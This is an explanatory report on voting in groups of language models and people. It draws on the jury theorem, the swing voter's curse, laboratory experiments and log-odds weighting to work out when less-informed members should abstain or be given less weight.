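# When less-informed AI agents should abstain in ensembles, committees and debates

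## Committees, competence and abstention

Several language models, or several runs of the same model, can answer a question as a group. Each produces an answer, and a voting rule or another model turns those answers into one. Such groups are called ensembles, committees, panels, debates or mixtures of agents. A *member* is one model, or a single run of a model, whose answer is used in the group's decision. Developers build groups because members can correct one another's mistakes, but a group can also do worse than its best member.

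Take a model that is right 90% of the time and let it vote with two models that are right 60% of the time, all three erring independently. If the strong model is right, the majority is right as long as at least one of the weaker two agrees, which has probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the strong model is wrong, both weaker models have to be right, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The group's accuracy is therefore

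0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

The three together are right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong model alone. If both weaker members *abstained* (withheld their votes while the group still decided), accuracy would return to 90%.

Both weaker models do better than a coin toss, but they still lower the group's accuracy because each of their votes counts as much as the strong model's. Together they correct the strong model's error on 3.6% of questions (0.1 × 0.36) and overturn its correct answer on 14.4% (0.9 × 0.16). If the two partners had the same accuracy p, their votes would do more good than harm here only if p were above 75%, where 0.1 × p² exceeds 0.9 × (1 − p)². Whether a member is too poorly informed to vote therefore depends on how accurate the other members are.

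### Competence, independence and pivotal votes

*Competence* is the probability that a member answers correctly, either over a class of questions or on a single one. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, a theoretical study of voters who may answer "I don't know", defines it over a class, as the chance of being right on a random task of a given kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this general competence and distinguishes it from specific competence, the chance of being right given the facts of a particular case. General competence is the average of specific competence, weighted by how often each kind of case comes up. For example, a model that is right on 80% of geography questions might have a 95% chance of being right on four-fifths of them and a 20% chance on the remaining fifth, where a common misconception leads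 to errors.

Under *majority vote*, an answer wins if it gets more than half of the votes, so two votes for Paris beat one for Lyon. With more than two possible answers, the most common one may get less than half, as when ten votes split 4–3–3. A rule that picks the most common answer anyway is strictly called plurality, but papers on language models often call it majority voting too.

*Independence* means that, once the right answer is fixed, one member being wrong does not make another more or less likely to be wrong. Two independent members that are each wrong on 20% of questions are both wrong on 4%. *Error correlation* is the degree to which members are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if they were independent. If two of the geography models share the misconception, they are both wrong on 13% of questions, more than three times as many. The Stanford Encyclopedia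 of Philosophy explains that votes can have common causes even when they don't influence one another, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the problem, so keeping members from communicating does not prevent correlated errors.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings, using three classifiers that run on the same underlying model but have different examples in their input. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94.3% of the time. The paper attributes its result to weak positive correlation, but "weak" seems an understatement, because the vote gained one point over the best classifier when independence would have added more than seven. Using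 different companies' models does not guarantee independence either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) cite evidence that such models share wrong answers more often than their error rates predict.

A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. In a jury of nine, a juror is pivotal when the other eight split 4–4. In the opening case, a weaker model is pivotal when the other two members disagree, which happens on 42% of questions. The swing voter's curse is an argument for abstention based only on the cases in which a vote is pivotal.

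*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A calibrated model is right on 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration matters wherever a committee uses a *confidence gate*, a rule that counts a member's vote only if its confidence exceeds a set level. One of Karge's examples corresponds to a member that starts with no opinion of its own ability and then gets three practice questions right and two wrong. It should now be about 65% confident that its competence exceeds one half, so it votes if the gate is set at 0.5 and abstains if the gate is set at 0.75. That confidence concerns the whole class of questions, and the member may still have little chance of answering the next one correctly.

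### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for adding voters is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It assumes that the question has two possible answers, that all members have the same probability, above one half, of being correct (their competence), that they err independently, and that everyone votes. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with group size and approaches 1, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties.

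For three members with a competence of 0.7, either all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

A majority of five such members is right with probability 0.837. The gain can be calculated in the same way as the loss in the opening case. When two members join a single member, all with competence 0.7, they turn a wrong answer into a right one with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 and a right answer into a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063. The difference of 0.084 raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784. In a larger group, a new pair can change the result only when the existing margin is one vote, and it helps on balance whenever competence exceeds one half. Below one half, adding a pair lowers accuracy, so a majority of three members at 0.4 is right only 35.2% of the time.

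The opening case violates only the assumption of equal competence. Adding less competent members to a group lowers its average competence but also gives the majority more chances to outvote individual errors, and either effect can be larger.

It is also hard to have both independence and competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes are independent only if we hold fixed whatever helps or misleads all the voters at once, but on the questions where something misleads them all, their competence may well drop below one half. Suppose the geography models err independently within the easy questions and within the hard ones. A majority vote of three models is then right 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% under full independence. Adding more models that struggle with the same questions lowers the accuracy towards 80%, because the majority of a large group is almost always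 right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, point out that the theorem relies on an often unstated assumption that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote is unrelated to which side a voter favours. If Condorcet's equally competent voters abstain at random, the group just gets smaller. The effect is different when abstention is linked to knowledge. In Karge's model, members first learn from feedback how reliable they are, and a confidence gate then excludes the doubtful ones. The aim is a smaller but better electorate.

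### A member's abstention and a group's no decision

The word "abstain" has two uses in this literature. A member abstains when it withholds its vote and the group decides without it. The group gives *no decision* when it declines to answer or passes the question on, for instance to a person. Karge uses "abstain" for members. Tieman and Markou use it for groups. Their ensemble of five models answers if at least a set number agree, and otherwise "abstains".

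The two can have very different effects. Suppose only one of the weaker models in the opening case abstains. The strong model and the remaining weak one agree on the right answer 54% of the time, agree on a wrong answer 4% of the time, and split on the other 42%. If a split leads to no decision, the group is wrong on only 4% of questions but leaves 42% unanswered. If a coin flip settles the split, accuracy is 75%, which is worse than when all three voted. Only a rule that follows the strong model in a tie recovers the 90%. Whether one member's abstention helps therefore depends on how the group handles the remaining votes, and a designer has to count correct, wrong and unanswered questions separately, as Tieman and Markou do.

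Voting rules also differ in how they treat abstentions. Karge takes the majority among those who vote, so a single vote can decide the outcome if everyone else abstains. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, three judges label a solution correct or incorrect. A label needs two votes to win; otherwise the verdict is "Undefined", which can only happen if at least one judge returns neither label. One "correct" vote and two abstentions would thus mean "correct" under Karge's rule but no decision under *SLMJury*'s.

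A panel that abstains whenever its members disagree can discard many correct answers. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that in an ideal panel of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. Real panels with correlated errors have the opposite problem, because their members may unanimously give a wrong answer.

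### Voting, debate and mixtures of agents

In the simplest setting, members answer separately and a program counts the answers. The members may be different models or repeated samples from one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second method, called self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Weighting each chain by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for the chain's length, made no real difference (74.1%), because the adjusted probabilities barely varied between chains. Weighting by the unadjusted probabilities lowered accuracy to 59.9%.

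Repeated sampling can work even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers scatter. If seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, forty samples should yield about twelve votes for the right answer and four for each of the others. However, more samples make the vote settle on whatever the model answers most often to that question, even if that answer is wrong. In this setting, a member abstains when the count leaves out its answer, either because the member returned "I don't know" or because a confidence gate removed the answer. This changes only the count, since no other member has seen the answer.

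In a debate, members read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question, then read one another's responses and updated their answers over several rounds. A vote usually follows. The debates in *SLMJury* stop as soon as the three judges agree, and the majority decides if they still disagree after five rounds. One procedure in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) ends with a separate ballot, in which each member picks from a numbered list of all the final answers. So a member can change the outcome through its contributions to the discussion as well as its vote.

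Studies disagree about how much discussion adds. Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds and measured 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a plain majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested five copies of small open models on seven benchmarks and found that voting on the initial answers accounted for most of the gain. For both models in their main comparison, the plain vote had a higher average than any form of debate they tried. Their study deserves more weight as a general guide because it covers more tasks and more ways of arranging a debate.

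An agent can abstain from a debate by withholding its final vote, staying silent during the rounds, or both, and the difference matters when members hold different facts. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, whereas a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Agents without the decisive facts might well leave the vote to others, but those with them have to share them in the discussion, even when outnumbered.

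*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines models' drafts by rewriting them instead of voting. Each model in the first layer writes a draft, models in the next layer read all the drafts and write new ones, and a final model, the *aggregator*, merges the drafts it receives into one response. Its instructions include a warning that some drafts may be biased or incorrect. A draft's weight therefore depends on how the aggregator reads it, not on a formula fixed in advance. A model can abstain by returning no draft, or the system can drop its draft before the aggregator sees it. A draft marked "I am not sure" still takes part, because the aggregator can copy its content.

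Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models wrote better responses after reading other models' drafts, even when those drafts were worse than what they could have written alone. The benchmark used a GPT-4 model to judge which of two responses was preferable, not whether an answer was correct, so the finding may not be evidence against leaving out weaker members when correctness is the goal. Ability also varied by role. Of the six models, WizardLM was the most useful at writing drafts but well behind the best at aggregating them, so a model's score when working alone may be a poor guide to whether its drafts should be included.

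In all these settings, the members share the goal of a correct answer, and which answer is correct does not depend on how the group decides. Voters in an election, by contrast, may want different outcomes. In Meir and Ghalme's model, people abstain because the burden of voting outweighs the value of their small chance of being pivotal. A member that wants only a correct group answer loses nothing when another member's vote decides. Even with a shared goal, it is not always best for everyone to vote as they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty but votes to acquit. She reasons that her vote counts only if her eight colleagues are split evenly, in which case four competent people believe the defendant is innocent.

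## Why an uninformed voter can help by abstaining

The juror who votes to acquit considers only the case in which her vote decides the verdict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, applied the same reasoning to voters who can also abstain. Their paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996, begins with the 1994 election in Illinois, where about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only about 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the ballot. The effort of voting can't explain why so many people left the amendment question blank, because they were already in the voting booth. The paper's explanation is that voters who know little about a question can do better by leaving it to those who know more.

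In its main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone wants the alternative if it is cheap to implement and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters all believe there is a 90% chance that the cost is high.

Suppose the uninformed voters all act on that belief and vote for the status quo. One of their votes can then change the outcome only if somebody has voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know the cost is low do that. So whenever an uninformed voter's ballot matters, the status quo is the wrong choice, even though it is right nine times out of ten overall. She would do better to vote for the alternative. But if all the uninformed voters did this, the argument would reverse. Votes for the status quo would come only from people who know the cost is high, and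 each uninformed voter would want to switch back.

An uninformed voter can solve this problem by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters abstain, her vote can change the outcome only when exactly one informed voter takes part and she votes against them. She would then turn a correct decision into a tie, which a coin toss settles. This is the *swing voter's curse*, in which an uninformed vote matters mostly when it overturns the choice of informed voters. The name alludes to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease wins only because everyone else thought it was worth less, and so has probably paid too much.

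Abstaining can help a lot even when the uninformed voters' belief is usually right. Suppose nine uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the status quo is the right choice, and a tenth voter knows which choice is right. If the nine vote on their belief, the status quo always wins, and the group is wrong 10% of the time. The group is always right if they abstain, because the informed voter then decides.

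### The general result

The full model has two candidates, 0 and 1, and two possible states of the world, also called 0 and 1. *Partisans* prefer the same candidate in both states. *Independents* want the candidate that matches the state. Informed independents know the state, while uninformed ones know only how likely each state is. The number of voters of each kind is random. Voting is free, the candidate with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Partisans always vote for their favourite, and informed independents always vote for the candidate that matches the state, so only the uninformed independents have a decision to make.

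Under Proposition 1 of the paper, an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for candidate 0 and voting for candidate 1 strictly prefers abstaining to either vote. This holds when every voter has some chance of being informed, the size of the electorate is uncertain, and the number of other potential voters is even and at least two. Voters of the same type with the same information must also behave alike, and nobody may use a strategy that is worse than some other strategy whatever the other voters do.

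The proof is short. One extra vote for a candidate matters in two situations: if the others are tied, it turns a coin toss into a win, and if the candidate is one vote behind, it turns a loss into a coin toss. Now add up what the voter would gain from voting for 0 and what she would gain from voting for 1, each compared with abstaining. The ties cancel out, because a vote for one side in a tie helps exactly as much as a vote for the other side hurts. In each state, this leaves

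½ × [P(right candidate one behind) − P(wrong candidate one behind)].

Informed independents all vote for the right candidate, so in both states the right candidate is less likely than the wrong one to be a vote behind. The uninformed voter's gains from voting for each candidate, rather than abstaining, therefore add up to less than zero. If she is indifferent between the candidates, the two gains are equal, so both are negative and she should abstain.

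The proposition does not imply that every uninformed voter should abstain. A voter with a reason to prefer one vote may still gain by casting it. The reason could be, for example, a strong prior belief, when there is a chance that nobody is informed, or a known bias among the other voters.

### Seven voters, each informed with probability one quarter

Take a group of seven in which each voter independently has a 1/4 chance of knowing the right answer for certain. The others know nothing, and the two possible answers are equally likely. If the uninformed abstain, the group is right whenever at least one voter is informed, since the informed all agree. Nobody is informed with probability 0.75⁷ = 0.133, and then a coin decides. The group's accuracy is

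1 − 0.133 / 2 = 0.933.

If the uninformed vote at random instead, each voter is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The group needs at least four right votes out of seven:

35 × 0.625⁴ × 0.375³ + 21 × 0.625⁵ × 0.375² + 7 × 0.625⁶ × 0.375 + 0.625⁷ = 0.757.

So random votes cost the group almost 18 percentage points, even though they favour neither answer. They can outnumber the informed voters by chance.

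Even a single random vote lowers accuracy. Suppose one voter is uninformed and the other uninformed voters abstain. There is a 35.6% chance that exactly one of the other six is informed. In that case, a random vote contradicts the informed one half the time, and a coin toss breaks the resulting tie wrongly half the time. Voting randomly instead of abstaining therefore lowers accuracy by 0.356 × 0.25, or 8.9 points, from 91.1% to 82.2%. If none of the other six is informed, a random vote is as accurate as the coin toss it replaces, and if two or more are informed, it doesn't change the outcome.

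An uninformed voter with a strong prior may do better to vote, because here, unlike in the original example, there may be no informed voters. Suppose one answer has prior probability π and all the other uninformed voters abstain. If none of the other six voters is informed, her vote for that answer replaces a coin toss and raises the group's chance of being right by π − ½. If exactly one of them is informed, her vote lowers that chance by ½ × (1 − π). The second case is twice as likely, so voting is better if π − ½ > 1 − π, that is, if the prior exceeds 75%. With a 90% prior, she should vote for the favoured answer.

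A group's designer can do better by letting the uninformed abstain and using the prior only when nobody votes. With a 90% prior, the group is right 90.7% of the time if all the uninformed vote for the favoured answer, and 93.3% of the time if they abstain and a coin flip decides when nobody votes. If they abstain and the favoured answer is the default, the group is wrong only when nobody is informed (probability 0.133) and the default is wrong (probability 0.1), so its accuracy is 1 − 0.133 × 0.1 = 98.7%.

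### Voters who know a little

Most voters and language models know something about a question but can still get it wrong. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models a group in which competence on the question, q, varies continuously between one half and 1. Each voter knows her own competence but not that of any other particular voter. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, everyone wants the right one, and voters err independently.

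Such a voter always has some opinion about which answer is right, so it is less obvious why she would abstain. Consider what her vote does, given the votes of the others. A right vote changes a wrong outcome into a right one with probability

½ × [P(tie) + P(right answer one behind)],

because half of all ties would have gone the wrong way, and a right answer that draws level wins half the time. A wrong vote changes a right outcome into a wrong one with probability

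½ × [P(tie) + P(right answer one ahead)].

Her vote is right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q, so she should vote if

q / (1 − q) > [P(tie) + P(right answer one ahead)] / [P(tie) + P(right answer one behind)].

The other voters are correct more often than not, so the correct answer is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. The fraction on the right-hand side is therefore greater than 1, and a voter who is only slightly better than a coin toss should abstain.

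McMurray showed that some voters besides the very best should vote, however large the electorate. In a large electorate, even a highly competent voter can expect to have many peers who know more. Let r be the average accuracy of the people who vote. A 51–50 split in favour of the right answer is r/(1 − r) times as likely as a 50–51 split, because it has one more right vote and one fewer wrong vote. The same ratio holds for 5,001 votes against 5,000, so a one-vote lead is no stronger as evidence in a huge electorate than in a small one. A voter may have thousands of better-informed peers, but her vote matters only when the count is nearly tied, and in that case an unusually large number of them must have been wrong.

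In a large electorate, the probability of a tie lies between those of the two one-vote margins, and the cutoff approaches

q / (1 − q) = √(r / (1 − r)).

If the people who vote are right 90% of the time on average, the odds r/(1 − r) are 9 and the cutoff odds are 3, so anyone who is right more than 75% of the time should vote. The two partners of the 90% model also had to be right more than 75% of the time for their votes to help.

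The cutoff can be below the average competence. In one of McMurray's examples, competence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so the average is 75%. The cutoff is about 71%, and 59% of a large electorate votes. In another example, even the best voters are right only 51% of the time. The cutoff is about 50.3%, and 56% of the electorate votes. A voter with 51% competence would therefore vote in the second electorate but abstain in the first. If some voters become better informed, they become more willing to vote, but others may become more willing to abstain.

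### From strategic voters to a designer's rule

McMurray also proved that the voting strategy most likely to choose the right answer is a cutoff of this kind, and that it always excludes some people. Lowering the cutoff adds votes, which reduces the role of chance, but it also lowers their average quality. At the best cutoff, making more people vote would reduce accuracy, and so would discouraging those just above it. Everyone who votes still counts equally, so a system that gave better voters more weight could be more accurate (see "Abstaining, voting with less weight, or delegating").

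The optimal strategy is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that no voter can do better by changing only her own behaviour. McMurray bases this on McLennan (1998), who studied common-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff. If one player could gain by departing from the group's best plan, everyone else would gain too, so the plan would not have been the best. When a designer imposes the best rule on a group of models, a strategic member with the same goal would therefore have no reason to break it. The designer can reason about pivotal votes when setting the rule, so the members don't need to.

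But a common-interest game can also have equilibria that are far from optimal. One example is the 90% model with two 60% partners. If one 60% model votes, the two votes besides the other's own are either tied or two apart, never one apart. The other's cutoff odds are then 1, so it should vote too. If one 60% model abstains, the only vote besides the other's own is the strong model's, which puts the right answer one ahead with probability 0.9 and one behind with probability 0.1. The cutoff odds are then 9, so the other should also abstain. Both "everyone votes" and "only the strong model votes" are therefore equilibria, but the first is right 79.2% of the time and the second 90%. If everyone starts out voting, asking each member separately whether its vote helps would leave the group in the worse equilibrium, because a single abstention lowers accuracy further.

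The same trap exists in large groups. A footnote in *Information and Voting* (McMurray 2009), an earlier draft, describes an electorate in which 2% of voters are right 99% of the time and the rest 51%. By the large-electorate formula, full participation is an equilibrium because the average accuracy of 51.96% gives a cutoff of 50.98%, just below the weaker voters' accuracy. But if only the experts vote, the cutoff rises to about 91%, and it is best for everyone else to abstain. This is a second, much better equilibrium, although the footnote gives full participation as the only one. In a group of 1,000 with independent errors, a vote of all members is right about 89% of the time, while the 20 experts voting alone would almost never be wrong.

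Strategic behaviour can go wrong in other ways when one answer is more likely from the start. Mengel and Rivas (2017) found in *Common value elections with private information and informative priors* that small elections are not generally efficient. In some equilibria, voters vote against their own useful information even though they could abstain.

A designer should therefore compare whole groups of voters, not individual votes. If members err independently and their competences are known, an ordinary majority vote among a given number of members is most accurate when they are the most competent ones. The designer can therefore rank the members and calculate the accuracy of the best one, the best two, the best three and so on, up to the full group. Every size has to be checked because accuracy can fall when one member joins and rise when another does. If errors are correlated, the ranking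 may no longer identify the best group. The section "Who should abstain when errors are correlated" covers that case.

### Voting against a known bias

Some voters support one answer whatever the evidence. Uninformed voters who know this may have a reason to vote for the opposite answer instead of abstaining. Suppose two votes for A are certain. A tie then means that B leads by two votes among the remaining voters. Informed voters are more likely to produce such a lead if B is right, so an uninformed voter whose ballot would break the tie has reason to choose B.

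If the seven-voter group gains two extra votes that always go to A and the uninformed still abstain, the group is always right when the answer is A. When the answer is B, it needs at least three informed voters to win outright, and its accuracy is only 39.9%. Its overall accuracy is 70.0%. If each uninformed voter instead votes for B with probability 0.36 and otherwise abstains, accuracy falls to 82.7% when the answer is A but rises to 87.7% when it is B, for 85.2% overall. The uninformed votes contain no information about the answer, but they help by offsetting the two fixed votes for A, which are also uninformative.

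Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out how many uninformed voters in a large election should vote and how many should abstain. In one illustration, 36% of the electorate are partisans of one candidate and 28% are partisans of the other. The remaining 36% are independents, of whom a tenth are informed, so uninformed independents make up 32.4% of the electorate. About a quarter of them should vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, to offset the 8-point partisan gap, and the rest should abstain. If the gap is larger than the whole uninformed group, all of them should vote for that candidate. These proportions don't depend on which candidate seemed better beforehand.

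Offsetting makes sense when the biased votes must be counted. A designer who finds that two models always give the same answer can usually remove them, which would bring the seven-voter group back to 93.3%.

### Do people abstain when they should?

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested these predictions on 56 Princeton students. In each round, a group of seven guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately drew one of eight balls. Six were white and revealed nothing, while the other two had a colour that identified the jar, so every student had a 1/4 chance of being informed. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, and everyone received 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if wrong. In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for jar 1. The two jars were equally likely to be chosen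 in half the sessions, and jar 1 had a 5/9 chance of being chosen in the others.

Informed students voted for the right jar every time. The table shows how the uninformed students voted. The theory predicts that none of them would vote for jar 1 in any condition.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Voted for jar 2, predicted | Voted for jar 2, observed | Voted for jar 1, observed | Abstained, observed |
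|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | under 1% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

The 91% abstention rate in the first row is weak evidence that voters thought about pivotal votes, because people who hadn't might also abstain if they had no idea which jar was right. The rows with computer votes are stronger evidence, especially those in which jar 1 was likelier. Voters who followed the odds would have chosen jar 1, but far more of the uninformed voted for jar 2 than for jar 1. This doesn't prove that they calculated the chance of being pivotal, since voters who just wanted to balance the computer's votes would produce much the same pattern.

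These mistakes led to wrong group decisions when few people were informed. With no computer votes and exactly one informed student, everyone else should have abstained, and the group would then always have been right. But it was right only 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% when jar 1 was more likely. In the latter condition, a fifth of uninformed votes went to jar 1, which suggests that people are tempted to vote even when one option is only slightly more likely.

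Offsetting also became less reliable in larger groups. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2008) describes a similar experiment with up to 12 partisan votes. When the jars were equally likely and the 12 partisans were on the wrong side, accuracy averaged 50%, against a predicted 98%. That figure comes from only five elections, but accuracy was also lower than predicted with six partisans on the wrong side, at 83% instead of 99%.

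Other experiments give less reason to trust people's pivotal reasoning. McMurray cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2011) in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting. The jar experiment may have been easier because its uninformed voters had no evidence of their own to give up. Someone with a fairly reliable opinion has to work out whether it is reliable enough to justify voting.

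In *Let the Experts Decide*, Morton and Tyran (2008) studied whether less-informed voters abstain, using groups of three at the University of Copenhagen. Everyone received a hint about which of two boxes held a prize, and knew how reliable each member's hint was. In one condition, one member's hint was right 90% of the time and the other two members' hints 65% of the time. The weaker members abstained in 92% of cases. This was the best choice because the expert alone is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% if all three vote.

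In another condition, the expert's hints were right 83% of the time and the other two members' hints 79%. Everyone should vote in this case, because a majority of three is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the expert alone. Yet the weaker members abstained in 42% of cases, and in 30% of rounds both of them left the decision to the expert. The groups were right 84% of the time, so they lost most of the benefit of having three members. They probably didn't misunderstand the rules, since people abstained in only 6–7% of cases in groups whose members all had equally good hints. The weaker members seem to have deferred because the expert's hints were better, without considering how much better they were.

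In a third condition, two members had hints that were right 83% of the time and one had a hint that was right 79% of the time. The weaker member still abstained in 32% of cases, although this is never the best response when both of the others vote. The third vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then it replaces a coin toss with the weaker member's hint. The group would be right 91% of the time if all three voted, but 83% of the time if the weaker member abstained and the other two voted, which is no better than either of them alone.

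## Abstaining, voting with less weight, or delegating

The weaker members in these experiments could only cast a full vote or abstain. The designer of a group of models can also have the program that counts the votes give a weaker member less weight or pass its vote to a stronger one. A member that does better than a coin toss lowers the group's accuracy only if its vote gets more weight than its information justifies. Abstaining can correct this when all votes count equally, but if votes are weighted correctly and members' errors are independent, such a member never has to abstain.

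### The log-odds weight

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. Each member has a known competence p, the same whichever answer is right, and the members err independently. A member votes for A with probability p if A is right and with probability 1 − p if B is right. Its vote for A is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is right as if B is right. By Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent votes multiply:

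P(A given the votes) / P(B given the votes) = [product of p/(1 − p) over members voting for A] ÷ [product of p/(1 − p) over members voting for B].

The group is most likely to be right if it chooses A whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each member has the *log-odds weight*

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984) also derived it. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate.

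With natural logarithms, a member with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one at 0.7 has 0.85 and one at 0.6 has 0.41. A member at 0.5 has a weight of zero, so its abstaining would not change the result. A member at 0.4 has a weight of −0.41, so its vote for A counts as much toward B as a vote for B from a member at 0.6. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that a designer can negate the predictions of a member that is consistently wrong.

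Under this rule, a member whose accuracy is above one half can't lower the group's accuracy. Its vote changes the outcome only when its weight exceeds the other members' margin, which means its evidence is stronger than their net evidence for the other side. In the report's opening case, the two 60% models have a combined weight of 0.81, and the strong model has a weight of 2.20. The two weaker models can't outvote the strong one, so the group's accuracy stays at 90% even if they vote on every question.

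If one answer is more likely from the start, with prior probability π, the designer adds log(π/(1 − π)) to that answer's total once. The nine uninformed voters who all voted on the same 90% belief went wrong because their ballots counted that one piece of evidence nine times.

The formula also needs adjusting if a member's competence depends on which answer is right. For example, a lenient judge might accept 95% of correct solutions but also 60% of incorrect ones. It is then only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one (0.95/0.60), but 8 times as likely to reject an incorrect solution as a correct one (0.40/0.05). If several such judges err independently, one rejection outweighs four acceptances. A single weight based on the judge's overall accuracy would count acceptances and rejections equally.

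*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) for a member that answers correctly with probability p on questions with K possible answers. The weight is zero when the member does no better than a random guess, so with four answers a member must be right more than 25% of the time to get a positive weight, rather than the 50% needed with two. Below that level the weight is negative, so the member's vote counts against the answer it picks but doesn't help choose among the others. The formula assumes that members' errors are independent and spread equally across the wrong answers. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so several votes for one answer can be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

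### One expert and a growing number of weaker members

If an expert with a competence of 0.9 votes alongside members with a competence of 0.7, and all err independently, the expert's weight is 2.6 times that of each other member. Two weaker members therefore cannot outvote the expert, but three can if they agree.

With four weaker members and equal votes, the group is right if at least two of them support a correct expert (probability 0.916) or at least three oppose a wrong one (0.652):

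0.9 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 0.652 = 0.890.

With log-odds weights, a correct expert needs only one supporter (0.992), and it takes all four to overturn a wrong one (0.240):

0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.240 = 0.917.

| Members at 0.7 | Expert alone | Equal vote | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.917 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.932 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.945 |

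If all votes count equally, the weaker members should abstain when there are four of them but vote when there are six. Their individual competence is the same in both cases, so no fixed level of competence can determine whether a member should vote. McMurray's cutoff for large electorates also depends on who else votes. With log-odds weights, there is no need to decide who should abstain, and the weighted vote is at least as accurate as either alternative in every row.

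With the weights in the first row, the group does no better than the expert alone. Ai and colleagues proved that the weighted vote is strictly better than the best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. They also showed that equal votes are optimal when all members are equally competent, so weighting matters only when members differ in competence.

A weak member's vote may still not be worth paying for. Berend and Kontorovich showed that the weighted vote's error is small only if the sum of (p − ½) × w over all members is large. The expert contributes 0.88 to this sum, a member at 0.7 contributes 0.17, and a member at 0.6 contributes 0.04. By this measure, the expert is worth about five members at 0.7 or 22 at 0.6. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if the budget allows only k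 models, the k most accurate are the best choice under independence, as in an equal vote.

### When the competences are uncertain

All these figures assume that the designer knows each member's competence. In practice, the designer has to estimate it, usually from test questions with known answers. Small errors in these estimates often don't change any decisions, because the weights only determine which groups of members can outvote the rest. For example, giving the expert three votes and everyone else one leads to the same decisions as the log-odds weights in every row of the table.

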